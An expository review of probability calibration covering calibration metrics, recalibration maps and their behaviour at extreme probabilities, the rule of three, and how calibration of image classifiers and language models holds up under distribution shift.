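# How model confidence fails at extreme probabilities, and whether recalibration survives distribution shift

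## What calibration, tails and distribution shift mean

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. Weather services, hospital risk scores, spam filters, image classifiers, language models and people who bet on elections all produce them. A set of forecasts is calibrated when events happen about as often as forecast, so about 90% of the cases given 90% turn out true. Forecasts can be calibrated in the middle of the scale but not near the ends, or in one population but not in another. The usual remedy is a recalibration map, a function that is fitted on cases with known outcomes and corrects each stated probability.

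*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that calibration can only be judged over a large and varied set of forecasts, not from a single one. If the forecast is a 99.9% chance of rain tomorrow, a dry day wouldn't show it was wrong, because it left a one-in-a-thousand chance of no rain, and a wet day wouldn't show it was right, because a 70% forecast would also have allowed for rain. About fifty days are enough for a rough check of 80% forecasts, but checking 99.9% forecasts takes thousands, and few forecasters ever collect that many.

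High-stakes decisions often depend on these extreme probabilities. If missing an event is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, acting whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%, minimises expected loss. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model can be miscalibrated over most of its range and still support the right decision, provided it puts cases on the correct side of the threshold. But a model with excellent calibration on average may be badly miscalibrated at the 0.1% threshold.

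### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

Write Y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and S for the stated probability. Calibration then means

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every value s.

Because few cases share exactly the same score, calibration checks usually group cases with similar scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that came true on the vertical axis. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If it is overconfident, points fall below the diagonal near 1 and above it near 0, because its scores are too extreme at both ends.

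Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce an early example, a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which is enough data for a usable comparison. The table has only one forecast between 80% and 89% and one above 90%, both followed by rain, and none below 10%. The ends of the diagram are therefore nearly empty, as they usually still are a century later.

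The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With N cases in all, nₖ cases in bin k, average stated probability pₖ and observed frequency yₖ,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |yₖ − pₖ|.

For classifiers with many classes, the common version of expected calibration error (ECE) bins cases by confidence, the probability given to the predicted class, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. ECE weights each bin by its share of the cases, which makes it a poor measure of calibration at extreme probabilities. Suppose 20 cases out of 10,000 get 99.9% and half of them turn out false. Even if those 20 have a bin to themselves, they add only about 0.001 to the ECE. Usually they share a bin with less extreme predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width, so the top bin runs from 93.3% to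 100%, and an error at 99.9% can cancel an opposite error at 94%. The paper also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk uses, but a bin that holds a single case can determine that whole score.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. For one case with stated probability p and outcome y,

Brier score = (p − y)²

log loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)],

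and one averages over cases. (Some works sum the squared error over all classes, which doubles the Brier score when there are two.) Both are proper scores: a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by stating the true probability. They differ sharply at the ends. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of 0.99 stated for an event that fails to happen, which costs 0.98 in Brier score and 4.6 in log loss. At 0.999 the costs are 0.998 and 6.9, and at exactly 1 they are 1 and infinity. The Brier score thus hardly registers the difference between 99% and 99.9%. If the true rate is 99% and the forecaster states 99.9%, the expected Brier score rises from 0.0099 to just under 0.0100, while the expected log loss rises by a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.070. The price of that sensitivity is that one near-certain miss can dominate an average over thousands of cases.

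Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives every day the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but is no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack discrimination, which is the degree to which true cases get higher scores than false ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn true case scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half.

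Roitman separates calibration from refinement with three spam filters, each run on 1,000 emails of which 600 are spam. Filter A gives every email 0.6. Filter B gives 0.95 to 500 emails, of which 400 are spam, and 0.05 to the other 500, of which 200 are spam. Filter C gives 0.95 to 400 emails, about 380 of them spam, and 0.20 to another 400, about 80 of them spam, and its scores for the remaining 200 also match the spam frequencies. A is calibrated but useless, because it gives spam and other email the same score. C is the filter one wants, because it is calibrated and also gives spam higher scores on the whole. Recalibration is meant for filters like B, whose ECE would fall from 0.25 to zero if 0.95 were replaced by 0.80 and 0.05 by 0.40. It cannot help A, because every email would still get the same score. Proper scores split into a calibration loss, which a good recalibration map removes,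 and a refinement loss, which remains.

### Two kinds of tail

In this literature, "tail" can refer to extreme probabilities or to the tail of a distribution, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve rare events. An extreme probability is a stated probability close to 0 or 1. A distribution tail consists of the rare, very large or very small values of some quantity, such as rainfall. A 99.9% forecast of ordinary drizzle is an extreme probability, but drizzle is not in the tail of the rainfall distribution. A 50% forecast that a river basin will get more rain in a day than on any day of the past thirty years concerns the distribution tail, even though the probability is not extreme. A 0.1% forecast of record rain involves both. The discussion so far concerns extreme probabilities. Whether a forecast distribution is right about its own largest values is a separate property, called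 tail calibration.

### Recalibration maps on the log-odds scale

Log-odds spread out probabilities near 0 and 1, such as 0.99 and 0.999, which look close together on the ordinary scale. The log-odds of p are z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.5 maps to 0, 0.9 to 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6, 0.999 to 6.9 and 0.9999 to 9.2. Each further nine adds about 2.3. The log-odds of 1 − p are −z, and probabilities of 0 and 1 map to minus and plus infinity. The common recalibration maps are simplest to compare on this scale.

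| Map | Corrected log-odds | Fitted numbers | Beyond the range of the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | 1 | continues a straight line through 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | a·z + b | 2 | continues a straight line |
| Beta calibration | a·ln p − b·ln(1 − p) + c | 3 | near 1 a line of slope b, near 0 a line of slope a |
| Isotonic regression | non-decreasing steps | as many as the data call for | stays at the last step |

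Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by one number T, chosen to minimise log loss on labelled cases. With T = 2, the odds become their square root, so a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.55, 0.99 becomes 0.909 and 0.999 becomes 0.969. Guo and colleagues introduced the method to calibration, dividing all of a network's class scores by T before the final step that converts them to probabilities. On a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Much of the method's appeal is that a single parameter leaves little room for overfitting. But a single T moves all probabilities towards 0.5 or all of them away from it, so it cannot correct a model that is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 99.9%.

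Platt scaling adds an intercept, which shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. It was developed to turn the unbounded scores of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into probabilities. If a probability p is entered directly, the output at p = 1 is only the logistic function of a + b. Silva Filho and colleagues found in simulations that the resulting curve fails to correct overconfidence, and they warn that it distorts scores that were already calibrated. Converting p to log-odds first solves both problems, because a slope below 1 then makes extreme probabilities less extreme, and a = 1 with b = 0 leaves calibrated scores unchanged.

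Beta calibration adjusts the two ends of the probability range separately. Near 1, the ln p term vanishes and b controls the slope; near 0, the ln(1 − p) term vanishes and a controls it. Setting a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.35 leaves 0.5 unchanged, raises 0.001 only to 0.0014, and lowers 0.999 to 0.978. A model that is overconfident only in its yes answers needs a map of this shape. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains that beta calibration reduces to Platt scaling when a = b, and to temperature scaling when c = 0 as well.

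All three formulas extend to any input, which is convenient but risky. If the fitting data contain only scores between 5% and 95% (−2.9 to 2.9 in log-odds), slopes of 0.8 and 0.9 are hard to tell apart, because they turn 95% into 91.3% and 93.4%. For a new case at 99.99%, about three times as far from zero in log-odds, the same slopes imply error rates of 6.3 and 2.5 in 10,000. The fitting data provide almost no evidence for choosing between the slopes, and none that a straight line is the right shape at such extreme scores.

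Isotonic regression assumes only that the calibration map never decreases. It pools cases with neighbouring scores until the observed frequencies rise with the score, which gives the non-decreasing function with the lowest Brier score on the fitting data. The map can be badly wrong at the extremes. If the 40 highest-scoring cases all happen to be true, the top step is exactly 1, and every later case with a score that high or higher gets a probability of 1. If one of those later cases is false, the log loss is infinite. Practitioners therefore clip the output to between some small ε and 1 − ε. With ε at one in a million, the log loss for that false case is 13.8, a figure that reflects the choice of ε rather than the data.

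Most of these maps change the scores but keep the cases in the same order. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states the following argument as a proposition. Let g be a strictly increasing map, and draw one true case with score s and one false case with score t. Then g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, and g(s) = g(t) exactly when s = t. The AUROC depends only on the order within such pairs, so g cannot change it in any population. The argument does not apply to isotonic regression, whose flat steps create ties, or to Platt scaling when the fitted slope shrinks to zero.

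A high AUROC in a new population is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are right there, and recalibration will not help a model that ranks badly. The guarantee of unchanged ranking applies only when each case has a single score. With three or more classes, temperature scaling preserves the predicted class within each case but can reorder the cases by confidence. At T = 1, a case with probabilities (0.52, 0.47, 0.01) ranks ahead of one with (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). At T = 0.5, their top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.67, which reverses the order. Fitting a separate map for each class can even change the order of the classes within a case, as *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) notes in reviewing work on large image collections.

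### Why the extremes are hard to check

How many clean cases does it take to support a claim that something happens less than once in a thousand? Suppose n independent trials produce no event. If the true rate is r, the chance of that is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − r) = −3.0, so r ≈ 3/n.

The last step uses ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, which holds for small r. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for n above 30, to keep them from reading too much into a complication rate of zero. Setting an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on a rate takes about 3,000 cases with no events, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The 40 true cases for which isotonic regression output a probability of 1 are compatible with an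 error rate of 7%.

Drug safety studies plan around this arithmetic. The protocol in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* called for 1,250 patients on the painkiller, because seeing no liver events would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The simple rule applies only when no events occur, and the investigators expected about 16 in a group that size anyway, so they added comparison groups.

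The same applies to forecasts of 99.9%. A forecaster who is exactly right at that level will miss about three times in 3,000 and has only a 5% chance of no misses. A record without misses would therefore suggest that the forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. Early misses would suggest overconfidence. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the probability of two or more misses in the first 300 forecasts is about 4%. That probability rises to about 80% if the true rate is 1%, but only to about 12% if it is 0.2%. A few hundred cases can therefore expose gross overconfidence, but detecting an error by a factor of two takes many thousands.

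For rare failures of any kind, the rule assumes independent trials, so 3,000 near-copies of one case provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate cases. It also applies only to the population the cases came from. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to subgroups by age and sex, each with its own n. If 150 of 3,000 patients are over eighty, a record with no events bounds the risk at 0.1% for the whole group but at only 2% for the over-eighties. Because 3/n is an upper bound, it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using cautious upper bounds in later decision calculations can backfire. With no events in 3,000 trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely would expect about 1 in 3,000, and one who starts with the Jeffreys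 prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, would expect about 1 in 6,000. The data cannot settle which starting point is better, and the paper advises stating openly whatever else one knows about the event.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Every check and map so far relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the data for training, fitting and testing come from one distribution. Under distribution shift, that assumption fails because the source, where the model or map was fitted, differs from the target, where it is used. How much calibration can be preserved depends on which part of the distribution has changed. X denotes the inputs of a case, such as a patient's measurements.

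- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change, while the chance of the event given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. A hospital begins to see older patients, and a patient of any given age and condition runs the same risk as before.
- **Label shift**: the base rate P(Y) changes, while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X | Y), stay the same. A disease becomes rarer, and those who have it show the same symptoms.
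- **Conditional shift**: the relation between score and outcome changes. A score of 0.9 that used to go with 90% true cases now goes with 60%, and neither a new mix of inputs nor a new base rate accounts for it.

Covariate shift can break a score's calibration even though the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, because many different inputs can share a score. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to two kinds of case in equal numbers, one true every time and the other true 80% of the time. The score is calibrated, since 90% of these cases are true overall. If the target contains only the second kind, just 80% of the cases scored 0.9 are true. Conditional shift is the hardest of the three, because unlabelled target data may not reveal it, and Afrin and Shihab prove that without further assumptions no method can guarantee a repair from such data.

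Label shift is the friendliest, since it has an exact correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from a case-control study: researchers pick 50% patients and 50% healthy people, train a classifier on them, and then apply it to a public in which the disease is much rarer. Medical models often meet this situation, Flores and colleagues note, because developers deliberately train on more balanced data than the clinic will supply. Let the base rate be π₀ in the source and π in the target. Bayes' theorem, in the form of odds, gives

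P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)] · [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is the same in both populations, because label shift leaves P(X | Y) alone. Dividing the target's equation by the source's removes it. If p is the calibrated probability in the source and q the one in the target, taking logarithms leaves

log-odds(q) = log-odds(p) + log-odds(π) − log-odds(π₀).

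The correction is a constant shift, equivalent to Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept that depends only on the two base rates.

Suppose an alarm gives a score of 0.9 and was calibrated on data in which half the cases were positive. If it is then used where only 1 case in 10,000 is positive, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, from 9:1 to 9:9,999, and q is 0.09%. Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 9% of positive cases and 1% of negative cases get this score, which makes it 0.9 in a balanced sample. Among a million target cases, 100 are positive and 9 of them get the score, while 999,900 are negative and 9,999 of them get it. Nine out of 10,008 is 0.09%. The score is still nine times as likely for a positive case as for a negative one, but about 999 in 1,000 of these alarms are false.

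The shift also makes predictions in the target depend on extreme source scores. A source score of 0.9999 corresponds to a probability of 50% in this target, and a score of 0.999 to only 9%. The scores worth acting on therefore lie in the top thousandth of the source scale, where there are few data for fitting and errors barely change ECE. Because the correction only adds a constant to the log-odds, any error in the source log-odds carries over in full. If a model outputs 0.9999 where 0.999 would be right, an error that no ordinary reliability diagram would reveal, the corrected probability is 50% when it should be 9%.

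The correction therefore needs source probabilities that are accurate in the tails, and it needs the target base rate, which an ordinary recalibration map does not supply. Platt scaling and isotonic regression improve the source probabilities but do not adapt them to a new base rate, according to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026). When the base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled target cases. They correct all the scores with a guessed base rate, use the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stabilises. On artificial data, with a network trained on balanced classes and test sets of 1,000 cases, the estimate averaged 21.4% when the true rate was 20%, and 14.7% when it was 10%. The procedure still raised accuracy in the 10% case from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the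 true rate would have allowed. But the estimate was worse at the lower rate, and even that rate is a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000.

Training can also introduce a shift of the same form. When positives are rare, developers often give each one a weight w. In theory, this adds ln w to the log-odds, so subtracting ln w afterwards should restore calibrated probabilities. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* cites a finding by Caplin and colleagues that this subtraction fails on a trained binary classifier. The correction works for a model that has learned the weighted probabilities exactly, but a trained network may not have done so.

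## Image classifiers on corrupted and unfamiliar pictures

Recalibrating neural networks after training became standard practice with image classifiers, and researchers later used these models in the first large tests of recalibration under distribution shift. An image classifier computes a score zₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all classes.

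In the mid-2000s, neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that by 2017 networks were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an old design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, but a 110-layer ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy.

### Why training pushes confidence towards 1

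Classifiers learn by minimising log loss on the training images, which in this setting usually goes by the name of cross-entropy. For one image with true class y, the loss is

ln(1 + Σₖ≠ᵧ e^(−(zᵧ − zₖ))).

Once the true class has the highest score on every training image, all the gaps zᵧ − zₖ are positive. Doubling every score then doubles every gap, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The loss approaches zero only as confidence approaches 1, so training can always reduce it further by making the network more confident.

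On new images some predictions are wrong, and the extra confidence increases the log loss on those. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so its probabilities became less accurate even as it classified more images correctly. They also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks and in networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they do not claim to have shown causation.

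Temperature scaling corrected most of the calibration error. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut ECE from 0.055 to 0.019. More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling, which recombines all the class scores linearly, has 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100 and was fitted on only 5,000 images. It raised the 110-layer network's ECE by more than half, to 0.255. These results made temperature scaling the default method.

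### A temperature fitted on clean pictures

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on images that differed from those used for fitting. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on copies of the test images with 16 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five intensities. The label stays the same, so this is covariate shift as long as the object remains recognisable. They compared the plain network with temperature scaling and several methods that average over many versions of a network, including an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random starting points and dropout, which switches off random units on each of many passes and averages the outputs.

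Temperature scaling gave low ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption grew stronger. The table gives quartiles of ECE over all the corrupted test sets. The last column for each dataset shows the ECE that the worst quarter of its test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
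|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On both sets of photographs, a temperature fitted on clean images was still better than no temperature scaling. But scaling made the results worse for a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues created shift by replacing some of the categorical inputs with random ones. The median ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median log loss from 0.79 to 0.83.

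A small calculation shows why one temperature cannot suit every severity. Take a classifier with two classes and all the images on which its confidence is 99%, or 4.6 in log-odds. If a share a of these predictions is correct, the temperature that makes the confidence right is

T = 4.6 / ln(a / (1 − a)).

Suppose a two-class network's predictions at 99% confidence are correct 95% of the time on clean images but only 80% of the time on blurred ones. Matching confidence to accuracy then requires a temperature of 1.56 for the clean images and 3.3 for the blurred ones. Using the clean-image temperature on blurred images gives 95% confidence, which is too high, and using the blurred-image temperature on clean images gives 80%, which is too low. Fitting on a mixture gives a temperature in between, which is too high for clean images and too low for blurred ones. If accuracy on these predictions falls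 below 50%, no temperature can match it, because even an infinite one only lowers confidence to 50%.

Corruption usually lowers a network's confidence as well as its accuracy, which makes the problem less severe. A fixed temperature would keep working if confidence fell by the same amount as accuracy, but in these experiments it fell by less.

### Ensembles as a remedy

An ensemble can adjust its confidence for each image without being told how corrupted the image is. For example, five networks might each give 99% to one of two classes. On a clean picture of a cat, all five predict "cat", and the average is 99%. On a blurred one, three predict "cat" and two predict "dog", so the average for "cat" falls to 59.8%. The method fails when the networks make the same mistake with the same confidence.

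Of the methods Ovadia and colleagues compared, ensembles did best on most measures under shift. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals at medium and high severity, so size alone does not explain the gain. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median ECE (0.100) was no better than the plain model's, but its median log loss was lower (0.55 against 0.79). Part of that difference may come from extreme probabilities, to which log loss is far more sensitive than ECE, but better discrimination would also lower log loss.

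Even the best method was often wrong at high confidence when the inputs included classes the model had never seen. In a test on bacterial DNA, Ovadia and colleagues mixed sequences from the ten classes used in training with sequences from 60 others. Fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Later comparisons are less favourable to ensembles. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), ensembles of separately trained 50-layer ResNets were the most accurate on corrupted images, but a design that uses less computation by packing several smaller networks into one was the best calibrated. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene and found that ensembling alone did not reliably correct miscalibration under noise,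 blur or fog. The outcome depended on how the members' outputs were combined and on the calibration measure.

### Confidence far from the training data

Corrupted photographs still show something the classifier can name, but classifiers can also be confident about inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units compute max(0, t). Their confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

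1. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take any input x and scale it up to αx with a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and later come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
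3. In that last region, the score of class k is α·(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. Unless two classes tie exactly for the largest vₖ · x, the gap between the top class and each of the others grows in proportion to α, and the softmax sends the top probability to 1.

The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical vₖ in a region, which an ordinarily trained network should satisfy. Temperature scaling doesn't change the conclusion, because dividing the scores by T = 2 halves the gaps between them, and the network still reaches the same confidence roughly twice as far out. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change to the architecture can remove the problem. They also show that an older design, whose units respond only near stored training examples, gives the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

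The theorem has limited reach for images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and no picture can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up random noise images before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after they forced those values back into it, each of four networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

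Ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things produced a milder form of the same failure. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and still 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. A different training method, which penalises confidence on noise images and on the variations of them that make the network most confident, cut the 80% to 26% without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training images, average confidence was 76% with either method.

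### Newer architectures

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether the failures of 2017 and 2019 were specific to the networks of that time. They compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it, including corrupted images, drawings and photographs selected because they fool an older network. The best-calibrated models included two recent families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions (the small sliding filters of a ResNet). Their ECE also rose more slowly with corruption, both before and after temperature scaling on clean images. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption.

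When Minderer and colleagues compared architectures, the ones best calibrated on clean images were mostly the best calibrated under shift too. This qualifies the finding of Ovadia and colleagues that good calibration on clean data rarely carries over, which came from comparing methods applied to the same network. It does not refute Hein and colleagues, since nearly all of these test pictures still show one of the thousand classes. Minderer and colleagues also warn that ECE can mislead such comparisons. In one model family, changing the number of bins reversed the relation between accuracy and ECE, because small bins add an upward bias that is larger for less accurate models.

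Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found them underconfident on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.094 against 0.038. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it first cancels these models' underconfidence, and their ECE before recalibration fell as severity increased.

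Recalibration removes that margin of safety. Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which makes every probability more extreme. On clean images, this cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. On corrupted images, it added to the overconfidence. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and the more flexible maps also left it worse calibrated than no correction. After recalibration, the newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift.

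It is doubtful that the architectures themselves explain this robustness. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the earlier robustness to extensive pretraining on similar pictures. Minderer and colleagues had found that, after temperature scaling, ECE on clean ImageNet images was essentially unchanged by a 300-fold increase in pretraining data, but they made that comparison in only one older model family. Neither study varied architecture and pretraining separately in the newer models.

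### Satellite images under cloud

The largest recent failure of temperature scaling was on satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight encoders had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, then added simulated cloud at five severities to the test images of four datasets.

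On average, the classifiers were right on 84% of clean images, 34% of images at cloud severity 3, and 15% at severity 5. Their confidence fell much less. At severity 3, recalibration slightly raised average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on everyday photographs. Both groups had an ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so the data used to fit the recalibration contained little error to correct and no evidence of the much larger error under cloud.

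Averaged over the 16 encoders, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.003 at severity 1 but raised it by 0.006 at severity 3 and 0.010 at severity 5. Average log loss improved even at severity 5, by 0.31, but almost all of that gain came from one encoder, Prithvi, whose log loss fell by 4.9. Without Prithvi, the average gain is under 0.01. Log loss got worse for 8 of the 16 encoders.

Making near-certain errors slightly less certain can lower log loss a great deal while barely changing ECE. The correction reduced Prithvi's log loss at severity 5, but its ECE was still about 0.64, too high for its probabilities to be usable.

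Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, had the highest ECE of all the encoders on clean images (0.064) but the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). Temperature scaling raised its ECE at severity 3 to about 0.16, which would be expected if the model, like EVA, started out underconfident. Across all encoders, the ranking by ECE on clean images had almost no relation to the ranking at severity 3 (a rank correlation of 0.07), a less hopeful result than Minderer and colleagues obtained on ImageNet.

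At severity 5, ensembles lowered the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders by about 0.065, from 0.56, but had no effect on average for those trained on everyday photographs. Unlike in the comparison Ovadia and colleagues made, the five ensemble members here were linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so they shared its errors. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it to 0.108 on clean images.

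Lehmann and colleagues also counted wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence, looking only at the half of the images whose internal representation the corruption had changed most. These errors made up about 14% of all test images for the satellite-trained encoders and 6% for the others. The common safeguard of passing the least confident cases to a person misses such errors. Under heavy cloud, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions barely improved accuracy on the rest.

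The corruptions were simulated and the encoders were frozen, so full retraining on each task might give different results. Two other tests support the same conclusion, however. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling and isotonic regression often gave better calibration than the plain network, but their calibration worsened sharply under severe corruption, especially noise. The paper's own adaptive method had lower ECE at every severity, though its ECE also rose as corruption worsened. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a negative result for temperature scaling on degraded images and attributes it to a lack of discrimination, which rescaling cannot correct.

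### When people disagree about the label

All these tests score a prediction against a single correct label. For an ambiguous picture, 99% confidence may be too high even if the chosen class matches that label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about 51 people had labelled each image. If 60% of them chose cat and 40% chose dog, the target probabilities are 60% and 40%. Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary labels and another on the distribution of human answers, then compared their Brier scores on held-out images.

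The second temperature was about 1.3 times as high. With two classes, that would turn 99% confidence into about 97%. The Brier score improved by only 0.002 to 0.003, because people agree about most of these pictures. People disagree far more about whether one sentence follows from another. On that text task, the temperature had to be 2.2 to 3.5 times as high, and the score improved by 0.045 to 0.134. A temperature 3.5 times as high would turn 99% into 79% in the two-class case.

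The text figures probably overstate the effect of using ordinary labels. The dataset consists of highly ambiguous sentences, while the ordinary temperature came from a separate validation set, so part of the gap may reflect a shift between the two sets. Dogah also fitted the other temperature by minimising the Brier score, the measure used for the comparison, but fitted the ordinary one by minimising log loss. The photographs are less affected by such a shift, and their gap was small.

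## Language models stating how sure they are

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class, and a recalibration map can adjust these probabilities directly. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and when asked, it can also write out its confidence as a figure such as "95%". The written figure is a short string of tokens, and nothing in the model's design ties it to the probability of the answer it refers to. Many providers of commercial models withhold the token probabilities, so users often get only the written figure.

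### Token probabilities before and after post-training

On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities a model gives the tokens A, B, C and D already form a forecast. Open questions need an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

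By this measure, base models, which have only learned to continue existing text, were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics as long as they answered directly. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to log loss, which pretraining minimises. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. Training should therefore make the correction, provided the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first word. The same loss made image classifiers overconfident, but only once they had fitted nearly every training picture, and no language model can predict every next word of its training text.

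OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) became the standard reference for how post-training affects calibration. The base model's token probabilities were well calibrated, but post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made their calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. One Mistral model's calibration remained fairly good after fine-tuning on example answers, which still uses log loss, but deteriorated after preference optimisation, which rewards the answers that raters prefer and does not use a proper score.

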